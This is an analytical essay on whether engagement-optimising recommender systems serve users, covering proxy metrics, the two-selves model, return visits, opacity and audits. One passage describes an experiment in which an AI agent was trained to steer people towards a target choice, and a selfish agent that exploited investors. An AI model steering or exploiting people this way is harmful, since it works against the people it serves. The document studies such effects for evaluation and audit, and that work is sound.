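Value and noise are independent, and both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. We can set the scale so that the average video has a value of 0 and values have a standard deviation of 1. If r is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the value, the expected value of a video with score P is

E[V | P] = P / (1 + r)

The highest of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. When noise and value have equal variance, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, so the winning video scores about 5.4. Half of that, about 2.7, is value. When the noise has nine times the variance of the value, the scores have a standard deviation of √10, or 3.16, and the winning video scores about 12.2. Only a tenth of that, about 1.2, is value, and the other 11 points are noise.

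| Variance of noise relative to value | Value of the winner among 10,000 | Value of the winner among 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None (a perfect measure) | 3.85 | 4.86 |
| Equal | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Nine times | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Even with the very noisy proxy, the platform's pick is better than a random one, which would be worth 0 on average, and it keeps improving as the platform searches a larger pool. The winner's score greatly exaggerates its value, but the user is still better off than without optimisation. So in this case step 2 is false if it means that optimisation harms people, and true only in the weaker sense that the score increasingly overstates what they get.

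*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, since a designer who knows how noisy the proxy is can use Bayes' rule to discount the scores. The discount changes what people see only if the noise differs between kinds of item, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order. For example, a prank video that scores 4 in a category where r is 9 has an expected value of 0.4. A cookery video that scores 3 in a category where r is 1 has an expected value of 1.5, so it should rank above the prank video.

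These results assume that errors follow a bell curve, so very large ones almost never occur. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends critically on how often extreme gaps between the goal and the measure occur. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. When the gaps have a long tail, meaning that extreme ones are rare but not vanishingly so, the law is more likely to hold and optimising the measure can be counterproductive.

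As a crude example, suppose that in the case with equal variances, one video in a thousand is bait that scores an extra 20 points whatever its value. If the platform picks the best of 100 videos, the pool usually contains no bait, and the winner is worth about 1.6 on average. If it picks the best of 10,000, the pool contains about ten bait videos and one of them nearly always wins. The winner is then worth only about 1.1 on average, so searching a hundred times as many videos leaves the user worse off. If bait is also 3 points worse than other videos on average, the winner from the large pool is worth about −1.9, and the user would do better with a random pick.

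So a platform should worry more about whether bad posts can get extremely high scores than about how noisy its metric is on ordinary posts. Creators who compete for attention have a reason to look for bad posts that score this high.

### What the proxy leaves out

Even a proxy with no noise can cause harm if it measures only part of what people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell formalised this idea in 2020. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) summarises their result as showing that leaving some aspects of our preferences out of a machine's goal can be catastrophic when the machine makes optimal use of its resources.

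Suppose a woman opens an app to be amused and to hear from her friends. At first, her feed of ten posts has two amusing clips, two posts with friends' news, and six posts she has no use for. She wants some of both clips and news, so assume the feed's value to her is the number of clips multiplied by the number of friends' posts. The platform ranks posts by clicks. She clicks on the clips but reads her friends' news without clicking.

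| Stage | Clips | Friends' posts | Clicks | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Clips replace the useless posts | 8 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Clips replace one friend's post | 9 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Clips fill the feed | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

At first, the metric is a good guide, because the system raises clicks by removing posts that nobody wanted, and the feed's value to the user quadruples. Someone who judged the metric by this early record would have good reason to trust it. Once the unwanted posts are gone, the system can raise clicks further only by replacing friends' posts with posts that attract more clicks. Clicks keep rising while the feed's value falls to zero. A feed with five of each kind of post would have been worth 25.

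The reversal depends on several assumptions. The woman must care about the thing that the metric omits. The feed must have a fixed number of places, so that adding one kind of post means removing another, and the system must keep optimising after the easy improvements run out. The reversal also requires that nothing else protects the friends' posts, such as a rule that reserves two places for them or a habit of clicking on them. Clips must also be a poor substitute for friends' posts. If the value were the number of posts she wanted, it would rise from 4 to 10 in the first step and stay there however many friends' posts the clips displaced.

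These assumptions are plausible for many feeds but not all. People have limited attention, and platforms optimise persistently, using many engineers and A/B tests. But platforms rarely rank by a single signal. Twitter's published formula combined ten kinds of predicted engagement and weighted negative feedback heavily, so anything its users cared about had several chances to affect at least one signal. The result applies to whatever affects none of the signals, such as sleep.

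### A platform that only wants to help

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that the gap between engagement and welfare has a deeper cause than greed, which critics often blame because platforms earn money from attention. In their model, a platform that aims only to serve its users' welfare still gets it wrong, because it observes only what users do. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it, when the guest was hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

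In the model, two decision-makers share control of each user. System 2 is the forward-looking one that decides whether to open the app. System 1 reacts to the item on the screen. The names come from psychology, but the model doesn't rely on psychological theories about them. A user such as Marta, the viewer who meant to stop after an hour, sees a stream of items, and four quantities determine how her visit goes:

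- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2 while it still wants more.
- W is what she could have gained by spending the same time on something else.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the span of the content.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case she goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave. They call this moreishness.

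A visit has two phases. In the first, system 2 wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v̄ − W. Then system 2 has had enough. If the last item didn't catch system 1, Marta leaves at once. Otherwise she carries on until an item fails to catch it, which takes p/(1 − p) further items on average. System 2 gets nothing from these items and loses W on each. Her expected net utility from a visit is therefore

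S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

and the expected number of items she watches is

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 foresees all of this. If S would be negative, she doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose v̄ is 1.5, W is 1, q is 0.8 and p is 0.5. The first phase lasts five items, and she gains 2.5 from it. The second lasts one item, and she loses 1. The table compares this case with three changes the platform might make.

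| | q | p | Items per visit | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| More moreish content | 0.8 | 2/3 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Content of lasting interest | 5/6 | 0.5 | 7 | 2 |
| Very moreish content | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0, because she stays away | 0 (−0.5 if she came) |

In the second and third rows, session length rises from six items to seven. Both changes would look equally successful in an A/B test that measured only session length, although one cuts Marta's benefit by two thirds and the other raises it by a third. Running the test on more users would not help, because both changes do lengthen sessions by one item. The platform would need to know whether p or q had changed, which it can't tell from session length.

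If the platform keeps raising p in small steps, each step increases engagement and so looks like progress until p reaches 5/7, or about 0.71. A visit then averages 7.5 items, and Marta's utility is zero. If the platform raises p any further, she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever moreishness is the only thing a platform can vary, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero utility. They offer this as an explanation of why some of the heaviest users of a service suddenly delete their accounts.

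Content that appeals to the impulsive self is often more enjoyable for the reflective self too, so moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose that each increase in p raises the value of an item by the same amount, so that v̄ = 1.5 + p, with q and W as before. When p is 0, Marta watches five items and gains 2.5. Her utility rises with p to about 4.0 when p is 0.55 and she watches 6.2 items. Beyond that, sessions keep getting longer while her utility falls, until at a p of 0.87 she watches 11.9 items and gains nothing. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her utility only until p reaches 0.55. A platform willing to give up some engagement could stop there, but it couldn't identify that point from session lengths.

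Maximising engagement can also fail the viewer when system 1 plays no part. Suppose one repair tutorial has two clips, each worth 3 to the viewer, and another spreads the same lesson over ten clips worth 1.2 each. With W at 1 and p at 0, the first gives her a net utility of 4 and the second gives her 2, but she spends five times as long on the second. By one of the paper's theorems, maximising engagement can fail in the model only when the most engaging content is more moreish than the best content, or when it has a longer span but a lower value per item.

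Kleinberg and colleagues extend the model to a page that offers several videos at once, such as YouTube with autoplay switched off. A longer menu gives system 2 better options, but each preview is another chance to tempt system 1. If each preview has a 10% chance of tempting it, a menu of five has a 41% chance and a menu of twenty has an 88% chance. A platform that chooses the menu length to maximise engagement will therefore tend to make the menu too long. However, Kleinberg and colleagues also construct a case where a longer menu is better for the user and she watches less.

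The stylised model treats items as independent draws from an unchanging pool and leaves out habit formation. The tables also include only system 2's utility, since Kleinberg and colleagues treat the long-run self's preferences as the person's actual preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's complaint about an inner rational agent applies here with some force. If Marta's preferences at eleven o'clock count as much as her preferences at nine, the extra items are not a pure loss. But measurement is difficult whichever preferences are counted. Two changes that lengthen a visit equally can differ in value by almost any standard, and we can't tell from the visit's length which one occurred.

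The metric can diverge from users' interests even when their preferences are consistent. In *Recommender Systems and Supplier Competition on Platforms*, Fletcher, Ormosi and Savani (2023) assume consistent preferences and a platform that sincerely tries to recommend the most relevant items. The platform still has to predict those preferences from past behaviour, which its earlier recommendations influenced. Drawing on the computer science literature, they describe how this can produce systematic biases, for example towards items that are already popular or established. A new song that a listener would love has no record of plays, so the system has little basis for recommending it to her, and the song remains unplayed.

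### Whether people return only to what serves them

Defenders of engagement can reply that session length is the wrong behaviour to measure, and that return visits are much better evidence of users' interests. Marta may keep watching until midnight on impulse, but when she decides whether to reopen the app the next evening, that impulse has passed and she knows what the last visit was like. Over months people learn which services waste their time and drop them, especially if they pay a subscription. On this view, a platform that optimises for return visits is optimising for a considered judgement that Marta makes repeatedly and is best placed to make, and she would leave for any rival that served her better. The Netflix engineer who thought that the company's interests should in theory match its customers' was relying on an argument of this kind. The argument has some support in news, where,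 according to *How media competition fuels the spread of misinformation*, the public responds less over time to sources of low credibility as it grows wary of deceit.

The two-selves model partly supports the defence. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform should look at how many people use it as well as how long they stay. In their example, people's alternatives differ, with W spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. They set q to 0.5 and make more moreish content somewhat more valuable, with v̄ = 1 + 0.7p. The equations give the following averages at three levels of moreishness.

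| p | Items per visit | Share of people who visit | Items per person, counting those who stay away | Utility per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 100% | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 2.7 | 92% | 2.5 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 4.3 | 38% | 1.6 | 0.15 |

A team that measured only the length of visits would choose the last row. If it also counted the people who left, it would see total use collapse in that row and would choose something close to the middle row, where people are nearly as well off as the available content allows. Counting the people who leave therefore gives a platform a much better proxy for how well off people are than measuring only those who stay.

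Even so, a return visit shows only that the user expects the app to be better than the alternative, not how much better or whether the platform could have served her better. In the earlier example, Marta comes back when her utility is 1.5 and also when it is 0.5. A platform can take away nearly all of her benefit before she leaves, and it can take away more if her alternatives get worse. If W falls from 1 to 0.8, perhaps because her friends have stopped meeting in person and now talk only on the app, she will keep returning until p reaches 0.81 instead of 0.71. The defence relies on rivals to prevent this, but a rival with better videos can't offer her the same friends.

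The defence also assumes that people reflect before deciding whether to return to a platform. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that this fails when people meet a platform's content embedded in a message or on another site, because they have no chance to reflect and refuse. A notification that arrives while someone is checking the time probably has a similar effect.

The model also assumes that people judge accurately whether a service is good for them. System 2 needs a correct estimate of its expected utility, though not of the separate parameters. *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence* (Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people choose between sources when quality is hard to see. In each of 20 rounds, participants chose one of two advisers to follow, then bet on whether a lottery would come out black or white. Both advisers saw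 the same evidence about the odds. Participants saw both recommendations and the result, but not the evidence.

The experimenters programmed one adviser to always report the evidence truthfully. The other, strategic adviser told the truth when the participant had chosen it, but when the participant ignored it and the evidence was weak, it recommended the opposite colour with moderate confidence. Agreeing with the chosen adviser would have given the participant no reason to switch. The opposite recommendation was usually wrong, but when the less likely colour came up, the ignored adviser seemed better informed than the chosen one.

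Kurvers and colleagues derived this strategy from a rule for how clients update their trust. The rule multiplies each adviser's weight by the square of the probability they gave to the colour that came up, then rescales the two weights to sum to 1. For example, the chosen adviser might have a weight of 0.8 and give black a probability of 4/9, while the ignored one has a weight of 0.2 and gives black a probability of 1. If black comes up, the products are 0.158 and 0.2. Rescaling gives the chosen adviser a weight of 0.44, so the client switches to the other adviser after one round.

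Across seven preregistered studies with 802 participants, people came to prefer the strategic adviser over the rounds. The preference was strongest when the evidence was weakest. In one study, it was too small to distinguish from chance. Groups that voted on an adviser and pairs who discussed their choice also favoured the strategic one. Participants were most likely to switch advisers after a loss in which the adviser they had ignored had recommended the other colour.

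Participants' expected winnings were the same with either adviser, because the strategic adviser was honest whenever a participant had chosen it. The experiments therefore show that people can consistently return to one source over another even when it serves them no better, so return visits alone don't establish quality. They don't show that competition makes people worse off. Human advisers seem to use a milder version of the tactic. *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving* reports experiments in which people playing the adviser generally overstated their confidence, and did so more when the client was ignoring them.

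How far this applies to recommenders depends on what they recommend. A lottery is an extreme case, because good advice often loses and bad advice often wins, so nobody can judge the advice by its results. People who have watched a film know whether they enjoyed it, but they are much less able to judge health tips, share tips or political forecasts. In those areas, a feed could win users by being boldly different, in the same way as the strategic adviser.

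*Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) reports a more favourable result for competition between recommenders, based on a toy simulation. The simulated users either cooperate with their neighbours in a network or exploit them, and users with an exploitative neighbour can try to replace them with one the recommender suggests. Carvalho counted these replacements as engagement. Among the simple rules he tried, recommending exploiters produced the most engagement and recommending cooperators the least, because users with cooperative neighbours stop looking for new ones. Recommenders trained to maximise engagement generally led to worse outcomes than those trained to increase cooperation. The simulated society generally fared better with competing recommenders than with engagement maximisers or no recommender.

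The simulation is biased against engagement because its users engage only when they are dissatisfied. That assumption is reasonable for a dating app or a job site, where the best recommendation ends the search, but not for a music service, where a satisfied listener keeps listening.

### "Functional misalignment"

In the two-selves model, a platform can raise engagement by increasing either span or moreishness, but the model doesn't specify which a real platform will tend to increase. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) proposes an answer. It defines functional misalignment as a structural mismatch between the predictable behaviour that algorithmic systems optimise and what people want, need or value. The misalignment is functional because the systems work exactly as their designers intended, so it can occur without anyone making a mistake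 or wishing users harm.

Lerman describes three mechanisms that reinforce one another. First, fast, emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent across people than considered judgements, so they are easier to predict, particularly when people face more information than they can handle. A system that learns from behaviour will then learn mostly about reactions. Second, what the system shows affects what people do, which becomes the data for the next round of training. The third mechanism appears only at the scale of millions of users, where content that provokes anger, envy or group loyalty can produce effects such as polarisation that no single recommendation would.

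Her clearest evidence on feedback comes from MusicLab, an experiment in which people rated songs by unknown artists and the site ranked the songs by earlier downloads. A few songs got most of the downloads, and the successful songs varied widely between identical copies of the site. The songs' quality, measured in a control condition, predicted their popularity poorly. A download is reasonable evidence that someone liked a song when there is no ranking, but the ranking makes it partly evidence that the song was near the top of the page. MusicLab had no personalisation and no neural network, so neither is needed for a metric to become a worse measure of its goal.

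Lerman's account depends most on the first mechanism, which is also the least secure. If reactions are easier to predict than considered choices, a recommender that ranks by its predictions will probably drift towards moreish content, and step 2 would hold for feeds in general. But people's lasting interests can be very predictable too. Someone who has restored old radios for ten years will probably watch the next video about them and be glad of it. Lerman builds a framework and a research agenda on other people's findings, and doesn't measure how much of a real recommender's success comes from each kind of behaviour. She also notes that researchers still dispute whether social media causes poor mental health, one of the harms she wants to explain. Finding out which way recommenders drift requires experiments on working platforms, such as Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter.

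### When engagement is a good guide

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove a result in the platform's favour. If no content is very moreish, and all content has roughly the same value per item, then maximising engagement gives users nearly as much utility as they could have had. More exactly, if p is never above some limit a, and every v̄ lies within b of a typical value v₀, the user's loss is at most

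2bT + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

where T is the length of a visit under the best content and W is 1. With a typical value of 1.5, a visit of five items, and both a and b at 0.05, the loss is at most 0.58, out of a possible utility of about 2.5. If moreishness can go as high as 0.5, the guarantee weakens to 2.05, which is hardly a guarantee. The user might still do well, but the theorem no longer gives any reason to expect it.

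The first condition is most likely to hold when people have to choose each item deliberately. A library app that lends one audiobook at a time leaves little room for impulsive, system 1 choices, so someone who borrows more books probably wants more books. Autoplay and endless scrolling make the condition less likely to hold, even if the videos stay the same. The second condition fails when a service, such as a general video site, mixes items that take similar amounts of time but do very different amounts of good.

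In the other models, engagement is a safer guide when few people have learned to game it, when what users care about leaves some trace in the data, and when the platform counts users who have left. It is also safer early on, while there are still useless posts to remove, and where people can tell afterwards whether they chose well. A shop that recommends batteries based on repeat purchases meets nearly all of these conditions, while a feed of short political clips may meet none. A rise in the feed's viewing time would not show whether the conditions hold.

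## What opacity hides and what it does not

If viewing time can't show whether a recommender serves its users, an assessor might try to find out how it chooses items. According to step 3 of the argument, nobody can tell by inspecting a trained network why it chose a given item for a given person. Step 4 is the claim that without knowing the reason, nobody can tell whether the choice serves that person. The two steps need separate tests because people often judge things well without knowing how they work.

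### Opaque to whom

In *How the machine thinks*, an article on systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters and search engines, Burrell distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical skill, and the character and scale of machine-learning algorithms. A company can end its secrecy by publishing, and a user who can't read X's code can rely on a programmer who can. Neither publication nor skill solves the problem of scale. Reading the parameters of a 100-million-parameter network at one per second, without a break, would take more than three years.

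In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) start from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't know all the elements that matter for justifying its result. They divide this knowledge into two abilities, accessing every step and checking them all in a finite time. An engineer who has every parameter of a network has the first ability but not the second. Humphreys thinks people are in this position with most computation in science, so deep learning isn't a special case.

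Under this definition, a process is opaque even to a person who knows nearly everything relevant about it. X's engineers may be unable to trace why the network gave a post a 0.10 chance of a reply, but they know that it forecasts replies, which records it learned from, and how much a reply adds to the score. Step 3 is therefore plausible if it means that nobody can follow the complete reason for a choice, but false if it means that nobody knows anything about how the system chooses.

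Users face a further difficulty because people stop noticing the tools they are used to, as Susser points out in *Invisible Influence*. Someone reading a feed looks at the posts and forgets that a system arranged them. Susser compares such systems to a cafeteria that rearranges its counter for each person who walks in.

A system's designers may understand exactly how it influences people, even when those people do not. In one of Susser's examples, Uber showed its drivers a map that marked areas of high demand in colour and gave the exact extra pay on offer there. In October 2015, it removed the figures but kept the colours, which encouraged drivers to travel towards a bonus of unspecified size. The change required no neural network, and Uber's designers understood it, but it was hard for drivers to see through.

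### The used-car argument

Schmauder, Karpus and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Nudging*, draw on a dispute about economics to argue for looking inside systems that devise their own nudges. In 1953, Milton Friedman argued that a theory is good insofar as it predicts accurately, whether or not its assumptions are realistic. Daniel Hausman, the philosopher who treats preferences as evidence of well-being, answered in 1994 with the example of a used car. By Friedman's standard, a buyer would need only a test drive. But sensible buyers also want to know how the car will run in freezing weather, so they ask for an inspection report or pay a mechanic to look under the bonnet. And when a car breaks down, its owner normally has it repaired instead of replacing it, which requires someone who knows what the parts do.

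Schmauder and colleagues apply this to nudges that succeed but have an unwelcome side effect. In one case, officials made a green energy supplier the default for people moving into new homes. The default worked, but the people who kept it were poorer overall than those who switched to a cheaper, less green supplier. The right response depends on why people kept it. If they took the default for official advice, officials might look into why richer people ignore that advice. If they were too busy to decide, it might be better to drop the default and give them time to decide.

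The officials in that case understood their own default completely but didn't know which human tendency made it effective. Someone assessing a recommender may not know what the network is doing, or may know that but, like the officials, not know why people respond to it. Schmauder and colleagues worry particularly about the second problem, because a system could learn to exploit a weakness that no psychologist has described. They therefore want cognitive scientists to help monitor such systems, and they also want the software to be explainable.

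The car analogy has limits. A mechanic can understand an engine by inspecting it because engineers designed each part to do something, but nobody designed the individual parameters of a trained network. Friedman could also reply that the buyer should take a second test drive in January. Inspection is most valuable where tests are slow, expensive or too late to prevent the damage. Unlike a car buyer, a platform can test a new feed on a million people within a week, but that test won't reveal a harm that takes five years to develop.

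### An agent that learned to steer choices

One of Schmauder and colleagues' two main examples is an experiment by Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. Players chose between two squares on a screen 100 times. After each choice, a smiley face showed that the player had won a cent, and a sad face showed that they had won nothing. Before each round, an AI agent decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it could not simply give one square more rewards. It was trained to get the player to choose one of the squares, the target, as often as possible.

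Training the agent on live players would have taken far too many games. Dezfouli and colleagues instead trained a small network to imitate 484 people who had already played without an agent, and then trained the agent against the imitation. When 157 new people played against the finished agent, they chose the target 70% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected when both squares have equal rewards. The game came from Dan and Loewenstein's *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019), which launched a competition to find out whether quantitative models of choice steer people better than psychological principles do.

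Dezfouli and colleagues worked out the agent's tactics without deciphering its parameters, by running it against the imitation and looking at where it placed the rewards. It tended to place rewards on the target when the player was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose that one, so most of the other square's rewards went unseen. After an early run of rewards on the target, the agent rewarded it only now and then, which was enough to keep the player choosing it and left rewards for later. Some simulated players tried the other square, won nothing and went back to the target. The agent then placed a reward on the other square in the next round.

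Researchers could understand the agent's tactics without understanding its network. It was less clear which human weakness the tactics exploited. Schmauder and colleagues point to the primacy effect, the outsized influence of first impressions, but the agent used different tactics on different players. Dezfouli and colleagues left the connection between the tactics and known biases to future research.

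Another game in the same study is directly relevant to step 4. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it with an agent. The investment was tripled, and the agent chose how much to pay back. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one agent to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings equal. The selfish agent made generous repayments at first, then cut them sharply and paid nothing in the last round. If the person invested 10 units, which became 30, the fair agent might return about a third, leaving each side with about 20. The final gap in earnings was smaller with the fair agent than with the selfish one. Both agents were the same kind of neural network and neither was easier to read, but an observer could tell which was better for the players by counting the money.

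The experiment is weak evidence about real feeds because a player's choice of square has no effect on her life, and because the agent controlled the rewards, whereas a feed controls only what is on offer. But it shows that a system can steer people between two equally good options without anyone giving it a theory of human psychology. The imitation network was also tiny, with at most ten units.

George, Iyer and colleagues later made this kind of steering easier to analyse. In *Attractor Inversion*, they replaced the imitation with a readable network of four units and mapped how a player's leaning changes over the game. They conclude that the agent changes the level at which a player's leaning towards an option settles, rather than pushing her choice by choice. For rounds without a reward, this level moved from −0.24 to 1.11 in log-odds, equivalent to choosing the option about 44% of the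 time before and 75% after. A player's level before the steering predicted how susceptible she would be, with a correlation of −0.60. The 36% who resisted had been nearly indifferent at the start.

George and colleagues propose an audit based on this result. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's behaviour log and flag anyone whose leaning has drifted outside the natural range. She would need the logs and the natural range, but not the recommender's code. In a laboratory, she can get the range from people who play without an agent, but on a large platform, nearly everyone's log already reflects years of recommendations. Because the audit detects steering rather than harm, it would also flag a user whom the recommender had led to a hobby she loves.

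### Treatments that worked before anyone knew how

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Other treatments had a convincing explanation but turned out badly. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and retinyl palmitate, a form of vitamin A. The researchers stopped the trial early because these people developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the control group.

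Opponents of mandatory explanations for medical AI argue that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, a careful test deserves more trust than a good explanation. They add that a doctor's judgement often rests on associations she can't fully explain. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to interpret, patients may die. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability against the charge that prioritising it may be a "lethal prejudice".

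Durán and Formanek take a similar view of computer simulations, which they call computational reliabilism. A scientist can be justified in believing a result that she can't check step by step if the process that produced it is reliable. She can't establish its reliability by surveying the computation, so her evidence has to come from elsewhere. They name four sources:

- verification and validation, which test whether the program computes what it should and whether its results fit the real system
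- robustness analysis, which tests whether a result survives changes to the model
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use
- expert knowledge

All four are available for a recommender's forecasts. If the network gives 1,000 posts a 0.10 chance of a reply, about 100 of them should get one, and an engineer can count how many do. But a good record of predicting replies doesn't make the system reliable at predicting what benefits users. Researchers running a drug trial can record who recovered and who died, while a recommender's ordinary logs contain clicks, replies and viewing times. A reliable record can replace an explanation of how the system works only if someone also measures whether users benefit.

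These cases refute step 4 as a general principle, since people can establish that a treatment helps or harms without knowing why. They don't justify trusting a recommender that nobody has tested, or that was tested only for whether it raised engagement. Blackman, reviewing the medical debate, finds a compelling case against black-box systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation. A feed is closer to the autonomous kind because no expert reviews its recommendations before the user sees them, though one bad video usually does much less harm than one bad diagnosis.

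Calboli and Fano (2022), in *Mechanistic explanations and the ethics of nudging*, extend the point to nudges designed by people. They argue that a designer's confidence about why a pension default should work is partly misplaced, so the default differs less from a feed than it seemed to. The effect of defaults is among the most robust in behavioural science, but nobody has a satisfactory account of its mechanism. Calboli and Fano discuss three candidates. Accepting the default may save mental effort. People may treat it as their starting point and experience any departure as a loss, which weighs more with them than an equal gain. Or they may read the default as a recommendation.

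Which of these is right affects how well a default will work. Suppose a government books everyone a vaccination appointment and asks those who don't want one to cancel. If people treat the booking as a recommendation, the policy will probably work badly for a government that most of them distrust. If they keep the appointment because cancelling feels like a loss, trust should make little difference. Officials who don't know the mechanism can't be sure that a default that worked in one country will work in another, or keep working when people encounter it repeatedly.

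So an opaque mechanism alone doesn't distinguish feeds from ordinary public policy. Calboli and Fano still want better explanations, so that citizens can scrutinise what officials do. A pension default is easier to scrutinise than a feed in one respect, because it is a single arrangement that critics can describe in a sentence and test as a whole.

### A recommender that anyone could read

Removing the opacity from an invented recommender shows how much of the problem it causes. Suppose a video site ranks everything by the predicted probability of a click, and its whole model is

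p = 0.03 + 0.08H + 0.04F + 0.02T

H is 1 if the headline withholds the main fact, F is 1 if the picture shows a face, and T is 1 if the viewer has watched videos on the topic before. Otherwise, each is 0. Engineers have fitted the four numbers to past clicks.

| Video | H | F | T | Predicted probability of a click | Without the H term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A teaser promising an interview it doesn't contain | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
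| The actual interview, with a plain title | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Anyone with the formula can see that the teaser comes first because its headline adds 0.08 to its score, which more than makes up for the unfamiliar topic. Knowing this doesn't make viewers better off, because the site still ranks by clicks, and clicks are as poor a guide to viewers' interests here as they would be in a deep network. Publishing the formula might even make things worse, because video makers could read it and withhold more facts to rank higher.

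A reader also can't tell from the numbers whether a pattern is good or bad for viewers. A headline writer can withhold a fact to trick people or to avoid spoiling the ending of a murder mystery, and the coefficient is 0.08 either way. To object to that coefficient, a critic has to know something about headlines and viewers that isn't in the formula.

Readability makes the fault easier to find and fix. If an engineer deletes the H term, the interview ranks first. She still has to check the results of any later change. If she refits the model without H, and it also has a term for exclamation marks, which most of the teasers use, that term's coefficient will probably rise and move some of them back up the ranking.

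This model is readable because it is short. A linear model with ten million terms would be about as hard to read as a neural network. An unreadable network can still serve people well if it has a suitable goal, as the fair agent in the investment game did. Opacity and a bad proxy are separate faults, so fixing one does not fix the other.

### What people can now see

X has done the most to reduce secrecy, by publishing its ranking code and then, reportedly, the weights in its score. Outsiders can search the code for rules that engineers wrote, such as a filter for old posts.

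An outsider would need the network's learned parameters and the user's data to reproduce a forecast for one user. She would also need the network's training records, which contain other people's behaviour, to find out why it learned to make such forecasts. A company has legitimate privacy reasons not to publish these records, whatever its other motives.

Users more often see a short explanation, such as "because you watched a video about cycling". Many of these come from a separate procedure that approximates what the network did, and critics object that they don't reproduce its actual reasoning. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximation can improve people's working understanding of a system and make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. On a feed, a rough explanation could help someone tired of cycling mute the topic, but it can't show her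 whether the videos were worth her time.

Explanations can also influence the people who read them. In one set of experiments, researchers modelled how people combine an AI system's advice with its explanations, then altered the explanations to push people towards particular decisions. This worked, and participants often didn't notice anything odd about the altered explanations. Explanations are therefore part of the choice architecture and need to be checked as well.

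Researchers who can run the network can learn more by changing its inputs. Suppose it predicts a 0.10 chance that a man will reply to a political post, and the prediction drops to 0.03 when they delete the quarrels from his recent history. This suggests that his past quarrels raised the prediction, but it does not prove it, because the edited history may be unlike any real user's, and networks can behave strangely on unfamiliar inputs.

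Researchers can also train a simple classifier on the network's internal values, for example to pick out users who are short of sleep. If it succeeds, the values contain information about tiredness, but the network may not use that information to rank posts. *Using deep learning to predict human decisions* takes a different approach and explains a network with theories of human choice, using data from 965 people who each played 150 rounds of a game with four options. A feed is much harder to model, because it has thousands of options and no points to count.

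### Four tasks for an assessor

Opacity affects some of an assessor's tasks more than others. These tasks can include detecting harm, finding its cause, predicting what will happen in new conditions, and repairing the system.

To detect harm, an auditor needs a measure of how people are doing and a fair comparison, such as a randomised trial of two feeds. She doesn't need to examine the network's inner workings. Secrecy can block her if the company refuses access to users or data, but the size of the model doesn't. She will find only the harms she thought to measure, though looking inside the network can suggest others. If she finds that it relies heavily on the hour of the night, for instance, she has a reason to measure sleep.

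Engineers can partly find the cause from outside by running A/B tests on the reply weight and other components, one at a time. This is much harder when the cause is a pattern that the network learned, because nobody can list all the patterns and switch them off separately. Even when a test identifies the component, the assessor may not know why people respond to it. One possible reason comes from psychology. The competing-advisers experiments suggest that people give too much credit to whoever happened to guess right.

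Opacity hinders prediction most. Dezfouli and colleagues trained an agent on a simple learning algorithm, and it got that algorithm to choose the target about 73% of the time. When the same agent was used on a network that imitated people, the rate was only 58%. Testing a system on one population may therefore be little help in predicting its effect on another.

A medical case shows how such a failure can stay hidden. One neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than the general population. The prediction fitted the data because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. If a hospital had used the ranking to decide who could go without that care, it would have put those patients in danger. A music service's network might similarly learn that people seldom skip slow piano pieces,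 but not that this is because many of them have fallen asleep. The pattern would fail if the service recommended the same pieces for a morning run.

A readable model would have made the asthma pattern easier to spot. Those who put testing first reply that hospitals should use a model only for the exact decision it was validated for, and should keep checking it afterwards. That is good advice for a diagnostic tool, but it is harder to follow for a feed, because the posts change every day and the platform frequently adjusts the system. The platform may have replaced the version being tested before a long trial ends.

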